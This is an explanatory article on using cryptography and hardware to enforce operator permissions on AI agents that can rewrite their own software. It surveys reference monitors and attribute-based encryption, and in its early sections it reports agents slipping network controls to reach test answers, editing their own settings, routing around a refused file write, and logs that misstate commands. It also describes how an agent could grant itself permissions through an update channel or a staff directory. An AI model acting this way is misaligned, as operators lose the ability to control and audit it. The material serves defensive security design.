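# Cryptographic and hardware enforcement of permissions on AI agents that control their own software

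## Permissions, enforcers and agents that control their own software

An AI agent is a language model and the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. The person or organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, decides what it may do, such as which files it may read, whom it may write to and which programs it may publish. Operators usually impose these limits by telling the agent about them or by adding checks to the software it runs in. Cryptographic and hardware enforcement instead uses, for instance, a key that the agent does not hold, a signature that other computers require, or a chip that the agent's software cannot alter. These methods matter most for agents that can rewrite their own software, because such agents can also rewrite any checks it contains.

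A hospital might run a maintenance agent in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The agent installs packages, repairs services and updates software, including its own, so it has administrator rights inside the machine. The hospital's policy, the set of rules on what the agent may do, lets it read cardiology records, e-mail staff and sign test releases of the hospital's software. Signing a release attaches a cryptographic mark that other machines check before they install it. The agent may not read any other records or sign production releases, the versions that run on the wards.

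An agent's authority is what the policy permits it to do, and its ability is what it can actually do. The two rarely match. Suppose an agent is permitted to read only cardiology records, but a file on its virtual machine contains a database password that gives access to every department's tables. The agent can then read records from the whole hospital, and the instruction "read only cardiology records" does not change that. Enforcement means reducing the agent's ability until, for the resources that matter, it no longer exceeds its authority. Choosing where to do this is difficult because the agent has administrator rights over nearly all of its runtime, which is the software it runs in: the harness that passes the model's output to tools, the configuration, the tools themselves and the operating system.

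The question became practical in 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's internal training and testing runs bypassed the controls that blocked their internet access, exchanged messages through unapproved channels, and in July broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed this; the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report says the models ran without the safeguards of its public products, so the episode is better evidence of what agents can do than of what deployed agents usually do. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that Anthropic has found similar incidents of its own. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026)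 concludes that the OpenAI case supports strict isolation and short-lived credentials but does not prove that every control must sit outside the agent.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the 1970s with human users instead of AI agents. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described how a shared computer might hold secrets that only some of its users could see. The threat was a user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs, and who might use them to change the operating system so that it skipped its security checks. The remedy was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a resource against a list of what the person or program making the attempt is allowed to do.

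One can write the list as a table $M$, with a row for each subject (whoever acts) and a column for each object (whatever the subject acts on). The monitor lets subject $s$ perform operation $a$ on object $o$ only if $a \in M(s,o)$. In the hospital's table, the agent's row has "read" under cardiology records, "send" under staff e-mail, "sign" under test releases, and nothing under other records or production releases.

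Filling in the table is the easy part. Anderson's three criteria concern the mechanism that applies it:

- It must be always invoked. A monitor that screens the agent's file tool but not its command line has a side door, and any program that the hospital exempts from the check becomes part of the security apparatus itself.
- It must be tamper-proof, so that the subjects it governs cannot alter it.
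- It must be verifiable, which in practice means small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Real software can meet this standard: seL4, a small operating-system kernel, comes with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification.

A monitor depends on the operating system and processor it runs on, and on whoever can change its settings. The trusted computing base of a guarantee is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy.

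The hospital could check access to its non-cardiology records in either the agent's harness or the records server. If the harness makes the check, the trusted computing base contains the harness, its settings, the virtual machine's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart) and the physical computer. The agent can rewrite all of these except the hypervisor and the physical computer. If the records server makes the check instead, and gives the agent a password that opens only cardiology records, the trusted computing base consists of the server, the hardware and hypervisor under it, and the accounts that administer it, none of which the agent controls.

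This suggests a simple test. Let $T$ be the set of components in the trusted computing base and $W$ the set of components that the agent can change. The guarantee can survive whatever the agent does to its software only if

$$W \cap T = \varnothing.$$

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a flaw in a component of $T$ may allow $W$ to grow, as happened at OpenAI. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report that they saw agents rewrite their own code, and they state that code under an agent's control must never enforce that agent's own sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it). Much of the hardware in this field is meant to make $T$ smaller or move it out of reach, including trusted execution environments, processor-protected areas whose memory the host operating system cannot read or alter.

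### Five degrees of control over one's own software

How large $W$ is depends on the agent. An agent may control its memory and prompts, its harness code and settings, the operating system, the model's weights, or the channel through which updates gain approval. These five degrees of control run roughly from shallow to deep, but they do not form a strict order. An agent with full administrator rights may well reach its model over the internet and so be unable to access the weights.

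**Memory and prompts.** A prompt is the text that the model receives as instructions, and memory is the set of notes that the runtime saves and loads into later sessions. An agent that can edit these can remove any rule that exists only as text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a memory file became part of the model's input in the next session. A note in the user-level file appeared in every project, and deleting the file did not remove the note, because the session transcript held a copy. Blocking a bad action therefore does little about its cause. As *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out, repair means finding and rolling back the note, summary or workflow rule that produced the action.

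Checks written in code still work at this degree, and a designer can use them to supervise the agent's edits. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a runtime in which the agent proposes changes to its own operating instructions, and only changes that pass validation against recorded cases become permanent. The threat model assumes a non-adversarial agent, and the runtime does not defend against one that manipulates the evaluator or stores its habits elsewhere.

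**Harness code and settings.** A coding agent's settings typically determine which tools it may use and which actions need a person's approval. An agent that can edit these settings can remove approval prompts, tool restrictions, spending caps and any monitor that the harness starts. Li and colleagues found that all three products could write to their own settings files in the most permissive mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in an intermediate mode. Each result held in all five runs. They did not show that the program then adopts the change.

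Other work suggests that this concern already applies to current agents. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), leading coding agents already generate parts of their own harness code and configuration. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that loosens a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then switches off the approval that governed the tool. Each edit looks minor on its own. In the experiments of *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), some requests led models to widen their own permissions, and a prohibition in the prompt failed when the request was reworded.

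At this degree, only controls that the harness cannot reach remain effective. *Infinity Machine* (2026) presents a research agent that edits its own harness. The system keeps credentials and scoring code outside the agent's container and scores each result in a separate sandbox, without relying on the agent's account of what it ran. The developers give no measured rate of attempts to get round this because they did not search the records systematically. They did find that two of the operator's own verifiers had been exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them, which is a fault in $T$, not $W$.

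**The operating system.** The hospital's agent has administrator rights over its operating system. It can change file permissions, user accounts, the local firewall, the security monitor, the log collector and the clock, so it can remove every check that depends on them. It can also undo a sandbox that the operating system enforces. It can read secrets that other programs keep on the machine, and doing so often doesn't require administrator rights. Li and colleagues found that, under all three harnesses, one process could read the API keys in another process's environment if both belonged to the same user.

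Logs kept on the agent's own machine deserve particular suspicion. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* cites an independent investigation in which roughly 7% of the transcripts examined recorded, in places, different commands from the ones the agent had executed. The discrepancies were small, and the investigators did not establish that any earlier entries had been successfully rewritten. Still, a hospital that wants to know what its agent did needs a log on another machine. At this degree, the hypervisor, the network equipment outside the virtual machine and the remote servers are all still outside the agent's control, at least at first. During the incidents that OpenAI investigated, one agent gained administrator control of the machine around its sandbox but was still restricted by the outer network controls, though it later got past those too.

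**The model's weights.** Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model responds to its input. An agent that can retrain or replace its model can remove trained refusals, along with any trained tendency to put the operator's instructions above text found in a file. The records server still requires a password, but the operator can no longer rely on earlier evidence about how the agent behaves, because that evidence concerned a different model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* therefore calls for new safety tests after changes to the model, in addition to guards on the agent's actions. The hospital's agent has this degree of control if the weights are stored in its virtual machine, where its administrator account can reach them, but not if they are on a provider's servers.

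**The update channel.** Operators change their agents, and the systems that restrain them, by installing updates. Each update must first be approved by a person, pass a test suite or be signed with a key. An agent that controls this step can remove checks on machines it has never logged into. Suppose the hospital's signing server refuses the agent's requests to sign production releases, but accepts a new policy file from any pipeline that can sign test releases. The agent can then use a test pipeline to submit a policy file that grants it the missing permission, and wait for the server to install it. This degree of control also raises the hardest design question for agents that their operators have authorised to change themselves, because the system must allow some changes and block others.

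Li and colleagues studied two approval mechanisms, one in Claude Code and one in Codex CLI, in which a language model reviews an agent's actions. Both failed safely when the researchers replayed malformed or missing replies, blocking the action in all ten combinations. But both reviewers receive text that the agent controls, and Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can write. The researchers did not try to get a harmful action approved, so they identified a design weakness but did not demonstrate a failure.

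### Existing defences against Anderson's criteria

*Ring-0 by Default*, named after a processor's most privileged mode, argues that a coding agent already does an operating system's job (managing files, processes, network connections and saved state) without an operating system's protections. Li and colleagues searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 mechanisms had a counterpart with essentially the same behaviour, and 65 had none. The researchers then graded eleven kinds of defence by Anderson's criteria, as follows.

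| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt; markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank or separate instructions | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks (code that runs before a tool call); limits on which tools the agent may call; tracking of where data flows; proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a formal language that code applies to each action; formal policy enforcement; a sandbox on the host machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

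Prompts get low grades because of how language models work. A model may not comply with a rule in its prompt, and hostile text can override the rule because both arrive in the same stream of text. Nobody can check in advance what effect a sentence will have on a neural network. The low grades seem right, however well the operator words the rule.

The high grades need more care. They are judgements about design, and the paper reports no attack success rates. Its own experiments also show how conditional a "yes" can be. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the agent's working folder, yet in all five runs with a real model the agent completed such a write by another tool, in four of them after a refusal. The check was always invoked on one path only. (Five runs is a small number. The authors give 57% as the lower end of the 95% interval for a five-out-of-five result, and they tested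 one model, in non-interactive use, on specific product versions.)

The "tamper-proof" criterion has a similar gap. Hooks get a "yes" because they run outside the model, where text in the prompt cannot rewrite them. However, Claude Code reads its hooks from settings files, and an agent that can edit those files may be able to edit the hooks. Similarly, a host sandbox holds against an ordinary process but not against an administrator of the host. The grade therefore depends on how much control the agent has. Li and colleagues conclude that a monitor must sit outside the model, but that this alone is not enough. For the hospital's agent, the monitor must sit outside the whole virtual machine.

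Few designers of permission systems have considered agents that control their own software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users set limits on an agent. Eleven base their policies on a formal method, and twelve enforce them deterministically, either with ordinary code or by asking the user. None has formally verified enforcement code, though two came with formal analyses of their architecture.

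All but one of the 21 systems assumed that the agent and its provider were benign, though not necessarily reliable. Ten of the systems check the agent's tool calls in case it makes mistakes or follows malicious text planted in a web page, but they are not designed for an agent that attacks the checker. The exception, GAAP, addresses a different threat, which is that the company providing the agent could obtain users' private data. Six of the systems have no stated threat model.

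Commercial products gave users little more information. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026. They found, for example, that an automatic reviewer in the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action without telling the user, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". The user could turn the reviewer off only by revoking access to the tool.

Michael and Roesner recommend verifying the enforcement code first, because it is a small part of any agent and a proof of its correctness would be very useful. This is good advice when the agent cannot edit that code. But the hospital's agent can replace a verified harness with an unverified one during an ordinary update, and the proof would then not apply to the running program.

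## Attribute-based encryption and what an agent can read

An operator can encrypt files so that no program has to control the agent's access to them. Attribute-based encryption (ABE) builds a rule into each encrypted file, such as "cardiology AND on-call", and a key decrypts the file only if the key's attributes satisfy that rule. An attribute is a label describing a person, program or file, such as a department, job title or date. Attribute-based access control uses similar labels and rules, but a server evaluates the rule and a program has to enforce the server's decision.

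### A rule that a server evaluates

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attribute-based access control system for agents that use tools. The operator writes rules on a central server. On the agent's side, a developer adds about ten lines of code to place a client between the agent's framework and its tools. At each tool call, the client sends the server details of the call and the agent, including the agent's identity, role and trust level. The server decides whether to allow the call, block it or hold it for review, and the client enforces the decision. The decision can come from fixed rules, a language model or a person. Rules can also depend on the session's history, so the hospital could block e-mail attachments once its agent has opened a patient's record.

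The hospital's agent cannot alter the server, but the client runs in the agent's own process. The agent could delete the ten lines, or leave them in place and make the client report a different role. The client is therefore in both $W$, the components that the agent can change, and $T$, the components that the guarantee relies on, so the design cannot bind an agent that edits its own software. Luo and colleagues designed the system to be easy to install in existing agents, and they report no measurements of how many harmful calls it blocks.

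The hospital can do better by having the records server, which the agent cannot edit, apply the rule before it releases a record. However, the server and every backup and copy of the data then have to be secure. Services were already spreading copies of their data over many servers in 2007, which made it more likely that an attacker would compromise one of them. In *Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption*, published that year, Bethencourt, Sahai and Waters sought to keep the data confidential even if that happened.

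### A rule inside the ciphertext

Ciphertext is encrypted data. In the scheme of Bethencourt and colleagues, whoever encrypts a file chooses the policy, and the policy becomes part of the ciphertext. Cryptographers call this form ciphertext-policy ABE. It consists of four algorithms:

- **Setup** produces public parameters $PK$, which anyone may have, and a master key $MK$, which only the key authority keeps.
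- **Key generation** takes $MK$ and a set of attributes $S$, and produces a private key $SK$ for whoever has those attributes.
- **Encryption** takes $PK$, a message $M$ and a policy $\mathbb{A}$, and produces a ciphertext $CT$.
- **Decryption** takes $CT$ and $SK$, and returns $M$ if $S$ satisfies $\mathbb{A}$. Otherwise it fails.

Decryption contains no check that an agent could skip. The agent can run the algorithm on its own machine with any software, but it can't recover the message without a suitable key. The person encrypting the message doesn't need to know who the readers will be. For example, a doctor can encrypt a record for whoever is on call in cardiology next week.

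The formal definition of security is a game. An attacker may ask the authority for any number of private keys, provided that none of them satisfies a certain policy. It then submits two messages of equal length, receives one of them encrypted under that policy, and has to guess which. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can guess noticeably better than chance. This test suits agents because it covers an attacker that has collected many keys, each with the wrong attributes.

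Key-policy ABE reverses the arrangement, so each file carries a set of attributes and each private key contains a policy. The hospital would label a record "cardiology" and "2026", and give its agent a key with the policy "cardiology AND (2025 OR 2026)". One key then holds the agent's permissions, which seems natural for an operator who thinks in terms of what each agent may do. But the person who encrypts a record controls access to it only by choosing its labels, and has to trust the authority to issue sensible keys.

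### How a policy becomes secret sharing

Suppose the hospital encrypts its cardiology records under the policy "cardiology AND on-call". The encryption algorithm treats the policy as a tree whose leaves are attributes. Each node above the leaves is a threshold gate, which requires a certain number of its branches to hold. An AND gate with two branches requires both, and an OR gate requires one. The algorithm chooses a random secret for the top of the tree and uses a technique called secret sharing to split it on the way down, so that only a set of attributes that satisfies the policy can restore it.

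A small example uses arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts. Let the secret be 7. For the AND gate the algorithm needs a straight line, because two points determine a line and one point does not. It picks the slope at random, say 3, which gives

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}.$$

The secret is the line's value at zero. The leaf "cardiology" receives the share $f(1) = 10$, and the leaf "on-call" receives $f(2) = 13 = 2$. A reader with both shares recovers the secret by extending the line back to zero:

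$$f(0) = 2f(1) - f(2) = 2 \cdot 10 - 2 = 18 = 7 \pmod{11}.$$

A reader with only the cardiology share learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the eleven values the secret might have, exactly one line equals that value at zero and 10 at one.

Other gates work the same way, with a gate that requires $k$ branches using a polynomial of degree $k-1$. If the gate had a third branch and required any two of the three, the third share would be $f(3) = 16 = 5$. The second and third shares would then be enough to recover the secret, because $3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 5 = -4 = 7$. An OR gate requires only one branch, so its polynomial is a constant and every branch receives the secret itself. Under the policy "(cardiology AND on-call) OR auditor", the OR gate passes 7 to both of its branches, and the AND gate then splits its 7 as before.

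This is a toy example, since anyone could try all eleven possible secrets. The 2007 implementation used a group whose size is a 160-bit number. It also kept the shares in exponents, as $g^{10}$ instead of 10, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the exponent from the result in that group.

### Why two key holders cannot pool their attributes

Secret sharing alone would leave a serious gap, because two people could combine their shares to open a record that neither may read. An off-duty cardiologist has the attribute "cardiology", and an orthopaedic surgeon on the night shift has "on-call". In the toy example, one could obtain the share 10 and the other the share 2, which together would open the record. Two agents could do the same, and so could one agent that had stolen a second key.

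Bethencourt and colleagues prevent this by having the authority choose a new random number $r$ for each private key. The key multiplies each share by $r$. If the cardiologist's key has $r = 4$ and the surgeon's has $r = 5$, the cardiologist obtains $4 \cdot 10 = 7$ and the surgeon obtains $5 \cdot 2 = 10$. Combining these gives $2 \cdot 7 - 10 = 4$, which is neither 4 times the secret (6) nor 5 times the secret (2). A colleague whose single key has $r = 4$ and both attributes obtains 7 and 8, and $2 \cdot 7 - 8 = 6$ is 4 times the secret.

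The full scheme makes this multiple necessary for decryption. It relies on a pairing, a function $e$ that multiplies exponents, so that $e(g^a, g^b) = e(g,g)^{ab}$. The authority keeps two random numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The encryption algorithm chooses the secret $s$, hides the message as $M \cdot e(g,g)^{\alpha s}$, and adds $C = g^{\beta s}$. For each leaf with attribute $j$ and share $q$, it also adds $g^{q}$ and $H(j)^{q}$, where $H$ turns the attribute's name into a group element. A private key contains

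$$D = g^{(\alpha + r)/\beta}, \qquad D_j = g^{r} H(j)^{r_j}, \qquad D'_j = g^{r_j},$$

with the last two repeated for each attribute and a fresh $r_j$ each time. Decryption has three steps:

1. For each attribute it needs, the reader computes $e(D_j, g^{q}) / e(D'_j, H(j)^{q})$. The parts with $H(j)$ cancel and leave $e(g,g)^{rq}$.
2. The reader combines these values up the tree, as in the toy, and obtains $e(g,g)^{rs}$.
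3. The reader pairs $C$ with $D$, which gives $e(g,g)^{\alpha s} \cdot e(g,g)^{rs}$, divides by the result of step 2, and then divides the hidden message by $e(g,g)^{\alpha s}$.

The third step works only if the $r$ from the attributes equals the $r$ in $D$, so pieces of different keys do not work together. The proof of this assumes that an attacker uses only the group's basic operations and does not exploit how a computer represents the group's elements. Its authors acknowledge that this assumption is a weakness.

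### What the hospital's agent gains by rewriting its runtime

Suppose the authority gives the maintenance agent a key with the attributes "cardiology" and "on-call", and the hospital encrypts its cancer records under "oncology AND on-call". Even if the agent's virtual machine held a copy of every record in the hospital, and the agent replaced its harness, operating system and decryption program, it still couldn't open the cancer records, because none of that software contains an oncology key. The stray database password that opened every department's tables would now give the agent only ciphertext.

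For the cancer records, $T$ no longer includes the agent's runtime or the server that stores them. It includes the key authority, the programs that encrypt new records and choose their policies, and every machine that holds an oncology key or an unencrypted record. It also includes the source of the attributes. If the authority issues keys according to the staff directory, and the agent maintains the directory, the agent can list itself as oncology staff and get a key.

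A fifth, optional algorithm lets the holder of a key make a new key for a subset of its attributes without asking the authority. The agent could use this to give a helper agent a key for "cardiology" alone, but not to add an attribute. Delegation is convenient, but it means the hospital doesn't know how many working keys exist.

A records server receives every request, so it can log requests, detect a sudden surge and stop answering. The hospital loses these controls if it relies on encryption alone, because an agent that holds both the ciphertext and a suitable key can decrypt ten thousand records without contacting anyone. The hospital is therefore better off keeping the server's password check and encrypting the files as well.

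### Copies, revocation and the key authority

Encryption keeps data from those who never had a key, but it has little effect once the agent has used one. The agent can save a decrypted cardiology record, send it to a colleague's mailbox or paste it into its own notes. It can also copy the key. In most practical systems, ABE protects only a short ordinary key that encrypts the record, so the agent could keep that short key and decrypt the record again later.

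*Overview and Considerations of Access Control Based on Attribute Encryption* (Hu, 2023; updated December 2023), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the drawbacks of ABE. In basic schemes, a key stays valid forever once the authority issues it, so withdrawing a permission requires an extra mechanism. The options are to include an expiry date among the attributes, refresh the keys periodically or maintain a list of revoked keys. A hospital can also re-encrypt its files under a new policy. This protects the copies the hospital controls, but if the agent saved an old ciphertext and its old key, it can still read that ciphertext.

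Expiry dates have a similar limit. The simplest method writes the date into the attribute, as in "on-call: 7 October", which requires the authority and everyone who encrypts to agree on exact dates, and readers to collect a new key for each period. Bethencourt and colleagues improve on this by treating the date as a number. The authority issues one key with an expiry date $X$, and a record encrypted on day $Y$ carries the condition $X \geq Y$. They represent a number with one attribute for each binary digit, so comparing $n$-bit numbers takes at most $n$ gates. An agent whose key expired yesterday cannot open today's records, but it can still open every earlier one, because the condition compares the expiry date with the day of encryption, not the day of reading.

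Time limits are hard to enforce because the decryption calculation contains no clock, and the hospital's agent controls both the decryption program and the clock it would consult. Location limits raise the same difficulty. If the hospital wants its agent to read records only during a shift or only from a certain building, a trusted issuer has to verify the condition and release a key at the right moment. Hu lists both changing conditions and deny rules among the things that ABE handles poorly. The tree has AND and OR gates but no NOT, so "cardiology but not contractors" requires a separate "non-contractor" attribute, given to everyone who is not a contractor.

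The largest risk is the authority, because whoever holds the master key can make a private key for any set of attributes and so decrypt everything. Hu describes the key service as a high-value target and suggests replacing the master keys often, which means issuing new keys to all users. Some variants of ABE prevent the authority from reading users' data, but they make issuing keys more complicated. An operator may want to be able to read its agents' data, but then it must keep the key service off any machine that an agent administers.

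Leaked keys are also hard to trace. A basic key contains attributes and random numbers, but nothing that identifies the holder. If fifty agents have keys for "cardiology" and "on-call", and one of them passes its key on, the hospital can't tell which one did. It may not be able to rule out the key service as the source either. Some schemes make keys traceable by adding an identifier, but this also exposes the holder, which is less of a concern for agents than for people.

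Adoption of ABE has been slow, which Hu attributes to heavy computation and limited policies. Hu also notes that widely used products such as Microsoft Word and Excel do not include it. The computation seems a minor obstacle for a hospital with ordinary servers, though a larger one for small battery-powered devices. On a 3.2 GHz Pentium 4, Bethencourt and colleagues encrypted a file under a policy with 100 leaves in less than three seconds and decrypted such files in a fraction of a second.

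### Quantum computers and the size of policies

Most ABE schemes use groups with pairings, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break them. Anyone, including an agent, can copy ciphertext today and keep it until such a computer exists, and medical records stay sensitive for decades. *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (Liu, Zhang and Fu, 2026) builds a scheme on lattices instead. Its security rests on a variant of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve this problem efficiently.

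In the new scheme, the size of the ciphertext also depends only on the chosen level of security, not on the policy. In the 2007 scheme, each leaf of the policy adds two group elements to the ciphertext, so 100 leaves add 200. The new scheme's policies can be any circuits in the class NC1, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Private keys still grow with the number of attributes they contain.

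These results describe how sizes grow, and a ciphertext of constant size can still be large. Hu warned in 2023 that lattice-based schemes were secure only with inefficiently large parameters, and the new construction does not resolve that concern. Liu and colleagues prove security only against an attacker who chooses which policy to attack before seeing the public parameters, but a real attacker can choose afterwards. Their proof also relies on succinct LWE, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary LWE. It dates from 2024, so cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in it.

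### Why encryption does not control writing

The hospital's policy also restricts what its agent may write, send and publish. Hu notes that ABE has no straightforward way to provide rights to write, modify or execute, and that these need other layers. Encryption uses public parameters, so the agent needs no private key to invent a blood test, encrypt it under "cardiology AND on-call" and put it among the real ones. It can also delete or overwrite a ciphertext that it can't read. A reader can detect a forgery if genuine records carry signatures, but ABE does not supply them.

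Controlling what an agent sends is even harder, since an agent that has lawfully read a record can send it to someone who has no right to it. Damgård, Haagh and Orlandi proposed access control encryption in 2016 to address this. Kim and Wu, in *Access Control Encryption for General Policies from Standard Assumptions*, describe it with a policy $\pi(S,R)$, which equals 1 if sender $S$ may communicate with receiver $R$ and 0 if not. The no-read rule requires that receivers learn nothing from a sender whose messages they may not read, even if the receivers work together. The no-write rule requires that malicious senders cannot pass any information to receivers with whom none of them may communicate, even with those receivers' help. Both rules come from the military security model that Bell and LaPadula published in 1973.

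Cryptography alone cannot enforce the no-write rule, as Kim and Wu point out, because a malicious sender can simply broadcast the message unencrypted. Access control encryption therefore routes all communication through a sanitizer, a party that processes each message before passing it on. In their construction this works as follows:

1. The authority gives each sender a signature on the sender's identity.
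2. To send a message, the sender encrypts the identity, the signature and the message together, and sends the result to the sanitizer.
3. The sanitizer holds a special key that cannot reveal the contents. Using the key, it checks the signature inside the encryption and produces a new encryption of the message, which carries the sender's identity in hidden form. If the check fails, it produces nothing.
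4. The sanitizer broadcasts the new ciphertext, and a receiver's key opens it only if $\pi(S,R) = 1$.

Without the new encryption in the third step, a sender could hide information in the random numbers used in its ciphertext, or pass off a plain message as a ciphertext. The sanitizer learns neither who the sender and receiver are nor what the policy permits, so an operator could hire an outside company to run it, provided the company runs it correctly.

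The hospital's sanitizer is another enforcer outside the agent's machine, and it must meet Anderson's criteria. The agent must have no other route through the network, and it must not be able to alter the sanitizer or obtain its key. Because of the cryptography, the enforcer needs to know very little. An extension by Kim and Wu would also let the hospital require a supervisor's signature on each message the agent sends to certain recipients.

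Kim and Wu's scheme needs only well-studied assumptions, and its ciphertexts grow polynomially with the length of the identities. Of the two original constructions, one had ciphertexts that grew exponentially with that length, and the other relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a much stronger and less practical tool. Kim and Wu compare their scheme with earlier ones on size and assumptions but not on running time, so an operator cannot tell from the comparison whether the system would keep up with a busy agent.

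### Encrypted retrieval and computation between agents

Agents often obtain data through other agents, and a database agent may fetch the wrong record or give a record to the wrong person. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of protection for these exchanges. Level 1 provides no protection and suits only public information. Level 2 protects retrieval, and Level 3 protects the results of computation.

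At Level 2 every cell of the database has a policy. When the database agent asks for a cell, a tool fetches it and encrypts it under that policy before the agent receives it. The agent passes the ciphertext to the user's agent, and the user can read the cell only with the right key. If the database agent fetches a manager's salary by mistake, an ordinary employee receives a ciphertext they can't decrypt. The system uses identity-based encryption, a simpler relative of ABE in which any string can serve as a public key. Here the string is the name of a policy. Because the scheme has no tree of attributes, the key service has to issue a key for each policy that a user satisfies.

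Level 3 lets the database agent calculate with private data. A wrapper, which is ordinary code around the language model, tracks the data the agent has seen and encrypts the agent's output. By default, only people who may read all of the inputs can read the output. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's, and she asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She may see either salary, but which one she gets would reveal whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The default rule prevents her from decrypting the result because it depends on Charlie's salary. The operator can relax the rule for approved tools, such as one that computes an industry-wide average.

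Karthikeyan and colleagues tested the system on several hundred scenarios with synthetic data. In the main Level 3 test, the agents chose the wrong database in 5.5% of cases, the wrong part of a database in 1.4% and the wrong tool in 4.0%. Another 3.5% of cases ended in a runtime error. The agents did everything right in at least 85% of cases. The researchers report no privacy leaks at either level, including in the cases that went wrong.

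That last figure reflects the system's design more than its performance under attack, because the threat model gives an attacker full control of the language model's output but none over the wrapper. The figure also relies on a narrow definition of privacy. In an additional test, a compliance agent told to refuse questions about people's rankings let through questions asking who had the highest or lowest value, yet the researchers still counted privacy as intact. The system depends on someone having attached the right policy to each piece of data, and an authorised answer may reveal more than the operator intended.

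The assumption about the wrapper fails if the agent has administrator rights. If the hospital's agent acted as the database agent and the wrapper ran in its virtual machine, it could remove the wrapper and read the data. Level 2 has the same weakness if the agent can rewrite the tool that encrypts the cells. Both levels could still protect the data if the tool and the wrapper ran on another machine that the agent doesn't control. Some of the tested set-ups also give the user's private key to an agent, which can then copy it.

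Fully homomorphic encryption goes further, because it lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Karthikeyan and colleagues offer it as an option at Level 3. The database agent then never sees the unencrypted data, so rewriting its runtime would not let it read the data directly. However, in their design the agent also holds switching keys, which convert a result into a form that a particular user can open. An agent that controlled its own software could apply a switching key to the wrong data and give one user another user's records. The wrapper, or something else outside the agent's control, still has to determine who receives what. The method is also slow. Sorting 50 encrypted numbers took about 150 seconds on a cloud machine with four virtual processors.

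## Encrypting parts of a model, and what software cannot withhold from whoever runs it

A company that supplies language models can use attribute-based encryption on the weights that a certain kind of task depends on, and give each customer keys only for the tasks that customer may perform. Without those weights, the model does the task badly, whatever prompt or harness the customer uses. The hospital's maintenance agent, for example, has to write code and e-mails but does not need to give medical advice, so the hospital could request only the code and e-mail keys. That would limit what the agent is able to do as well as what it can access.

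### How SecNeuron locks a task

*SECNEURON* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for models that run on the customer's own computers. The system encrypts the model neuron by neuron. A neuron is a small set of weights that combines numbers from one layer of the model and passes on a result, called its activation.

The supplier first has to find the neurons that matter for each task. It runs the model on sample texts from every task and records the average size of each neuron's activation, $I(t,n)$ for neuron $n$ on task $t$. Many neurons are active on everything, and locking those would damage the whole model, so the score includes a penalty:

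$$S(t,n) = I(t,n) - \lambda \max_{t' \neq t} I(t',n).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a neuron with an average activation of 0.9 on medical text and 0.8 on code scores 0.1 for medicine. A neuron with averages of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4, so it is the better one to lock. For each task, the supplier selects neurons from the highest score down until they make up a set share of the total.

Some neurons still end up on two lists. The system puts neurons that serve both medicine and code in a separate group, which a key for either task opens. Neurons on no list form a common group that any authorised customer can open, so someone without a key has no working part of the model.

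Each group gets its own key for AES, a standard cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The supplier encrypts these short keys with ciphertext-policy ABE, under policies such as "hospital AND licensed".

The customer downloads the whole encrypted model, obtains an attribute key and decrypts the permitted groups. The software then prunes the neurons that remain encrypted, since their random-looking weights would disrupt the rest of the model. It can identify these neurons without an index because wrongly decrypted weights include implausibly large values or, if stored as small integers, spread evenly over their range. This test made no mistakes on any model that Wang and colleagues tried.

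Extending permission to another task requires a new key instead of another download. For a 6.4 GB model, the new key was 694 bytes, and the initial encryption took 137 seconds.

### What the tests measured

Wang and colleagues tested one image model and six language models. The language models came from the OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2 families and had 6.7 to 30 billion parameters. The language tasks included code, health, e-mail, mathematics and stories. Accuracy here means the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text that the model predicts correctly, not the share of questions it answers correctly.

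Their summary claims accuracy below 25% on locked tasks and a loss of at most 2% on permitted ones. Their detailed results for five tasks are less tidy:

| Model | Locked tasks | Accuracy on locked tasks, before and after | Largest loss on a permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | Health | 47.2% to 25.7% | 0.5 points |
| OPT-6.7b | E-mail and code | E-mail 60.7% to 28.9%; code 71.7% to 25.0% | 3.7 points |
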